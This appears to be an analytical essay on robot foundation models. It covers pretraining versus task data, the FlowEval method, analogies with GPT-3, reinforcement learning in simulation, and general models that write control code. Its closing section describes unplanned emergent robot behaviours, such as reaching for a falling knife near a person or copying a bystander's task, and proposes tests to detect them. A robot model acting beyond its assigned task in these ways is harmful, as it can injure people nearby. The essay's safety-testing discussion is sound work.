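Generalist AI and Skild AI can both be right about pretraining if it replaces task data that somebody would otherwise have to collect. In Generalist AI's results, models without pretraining averaged 19% and GEN-1 averaged 99%. But the models without pretraining had only about an hour of robot data per task, whereas Skild AI is talking about tens to hundreds of hours.

The benefit then depends on how many different tasks a robot has to do. Teaching it 100 tasks takes 5,000 hours at 50 hours of teleoperation per task, 100 hours at one hour per task, and 20 minutes at one 12-second demonstration per task. For a factory that needs a robot to do one task for several years, 50 hours is a short time, and whether the robot succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time may matter more. In a home, where the tasks change daily, even an hour per task is too much.

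A user whose prompt fails needs to know whether ten more demonstrations would fix the problem or a thousand. The failure itself does not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues developed *FlowEval* to estimate it before any fine-tuning. The method works for models that use flow matching, which start from random noise and shift it step by step towards an action. Given a successful demonstration, one can work out the direction in which the noise should move and compare it with the direction the model predicts:

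agreement = (û · u) / (‖û‖ ‖u‖)

Here û is the predicted direction and u is the correct one. A value of 1 means they match exactly. Zhang and colleagues also measured the squared difference between the two.

Across four families of robot models, these scores distinguished settings that were part of pretraining from those that were not. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated tasks, using 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations of each. When the simulator was new to the model, the score before fine-tuning was related to how much the success rate changed with more demonstrations. When the model had already been trained on data from the simulator, they found no significant relationship.

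*FlowEval* cannot yet predict how many demonstrations a user should record. The effect of adding demonstrations differed between models, and more data sometimes made one of them worse. With 500 demonstrations, 29% of that model's training runs collapsed. A rough warning before fine-tuning would still help a customer decide whether a job is worth the effort.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that prompting works only on a robot whose body and commands match those the model was built for. Many users have their own arms, cameras and control software, so they will need some fine-tuning even if the model has already learned the task. Adaptation may take very little effort on supported robots well before it does on others.

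### Comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Several forecasts for robotics compare the field with language models. Ted Xiao compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, which suggests that useful products could follow within a few years. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places the field one generation earlier. It reports that robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables, while roboticists work towards a "ChatGPT moment".

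Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, places robotics' GPT-3 moment much earlier, in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model made by training a large language and vision model to produce robot actions directly. Lee notes that it took about two years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and several more to reach capable coding agents. On the same timetable, robotics' ChatGPT moment would have come in 2025 counting from RT-2, or would come in about 2028 counting from GEN-1.5.

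In April 2026, Generalist AI compared GEN-1's advance over its predecessor to GPT-3's advance over GPT-2, because some tasks had become reliable enough to be commercially useful. In August, it compared GEN-1.5 to GPT-3 because the model could learn from examples. GPT-3 had both properties at once, but the robot models have shown them separately. Fine-tuned versions of GEN-1 reached 99% success, whereas GEN-1.5 succeeds in 59% of prompted attempts.

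The comparison is weakest on data. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI did not have to record its training text from scratch. Ding Yan, a technology chief at the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, estimated that collecting 270,000 hours would take about 1,000 people more than half a year, 华尔街见闻 reports. Nobody can download a hundred times as much, and collecting it at that rate would take about 100,000 people the same time, which is conceivable for a very rich company.

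In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot models to develop as language models did, but doubts that imitation will be enough. Training a model only to predict what people do next rewards confident guessing when the model does not know, and does not require it to learn which actions cause which results. Language models became much more reliable once developers added reinforcement learning, which scores a whole attempt by its outcome. Robot developers now often improve reliability by training on people's corrections of a robot's mistakes, but Vedder considers it unworkable to do this for every new task.

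Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional physics simulator, using reinforcement learning there, and transferring the result back to real robots. A simulated robot can fail a million times without breaking anything. But it is hard to build simulations that are accurate enough, especially for cloth, food and other soft materials.

Physical prompts could make this easier. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from, and a robot that succeeds once in 100 attempts provides very few. If a prompt raises the success rate to 59%, most attempts succeed. Pretraining on recordings would then supply a reasonable first attempt, and reinforcement learning would make it reliable. Generalist AI already works partly this way, since it lists reinforcement learning among the ingredients of GEN-1.

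General-purpose models may also turn out to be better at controlling robots than specialised robot models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks policies by how often they outscore one another on robot benchmarks. In November 2026, the top two places went to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose models that control robots by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the leading policy of October 2024, are about 100 to 1. Since September, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 have doubled about every five weeks, compared with every five months over the two-year trend. Dedicated robot models have continued to improve at the slower rate.

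These systems are still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best one finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. GEN-1.5, by contrast, works at the speed of the physical task. If the recent pace of improvement holds for another year, Playground calculates that the leading system would finish about nine in ten of those tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each.

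Physical data are still needed despite the success of general-purpose models. The newest of these models do much better on robot tasks than their coding skill would predict, so Playground believes the laboratories have started to fine-tune them specifically for robots. Vedder writes that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was pretrained partly on first-person video of people and recordings of teleoperated robots. A company's large collection of physical recordings might therefore be valuable whichever type of model wins.

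### Abilities that nobody looked for

GEN-0's scaling law predicts error on a task that Generalist AI has chosen to measure, but it doesn't show what else the model can do. The company had charts of GEN-1.5's prediction error for eight months, but it didn't learn that the model could follow a demonstration until somebody put one into the context window. The model may have had this ability for some time, and it may have others that no one has thought to test.

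This has happened on a smaller scale too. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a robot model pretrained on 22 household tasks. The robot would back up, turn and try again after a failed grasp, and it would change its angle and try again after bumping into a door frame. None of the training demonstrations showed these behaviours. The model also had a lower held-out error on many individual tasks than models trained only for those tasks, but nobody could have predicted from that error what the robot would do after a collision.

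Retrying is useful when the robot has missed a cup, but less so when a person's arm is in the way. Generalist AI made the same point about GEN-1, warning that emergent behaviour can be a strength but also "at times a liability". Its examples include a robot that shakes a bag to settle an object inside, rearranges misplaced items or reaches for something that is falling. Reaching for a falling block is helpful, but if the object is a knife, it could injure someone nearby. The company adds that success depends on what each user wants, including what the robot should not do, and that it aims to get better at steering its models to match.

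With physical prompting, a bystander could conceivably prompt the robot by accident, because GEN-1.5 can sometimes copy a task that a person does with bare hands in front of its cameras. For example, if a worker opens a box of chemicals next to the robot, it might open the next one. Generalist AI has not reported any such incident, nor a test for it. A simple test would be to have people do unrelated tasks in view of a working robot and count how often it stops its assigned task to copy them.

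Developers could look for unplanned abilities more systematically by trying a fixed set of unusual inputs on copies of a model saved throughout training. The set might include spliced demonstrations, unfamiliar tools, people who enter the scene and instructions that conflict with a demonstration. A few dozen robot trials per copy would take days, which is short compared with an eight-month training run. The trials would miss any ability that nobody thought to test for, but they would show roughly when the others appeared and give the company a chance to restrict a dangerous one before customers found it.
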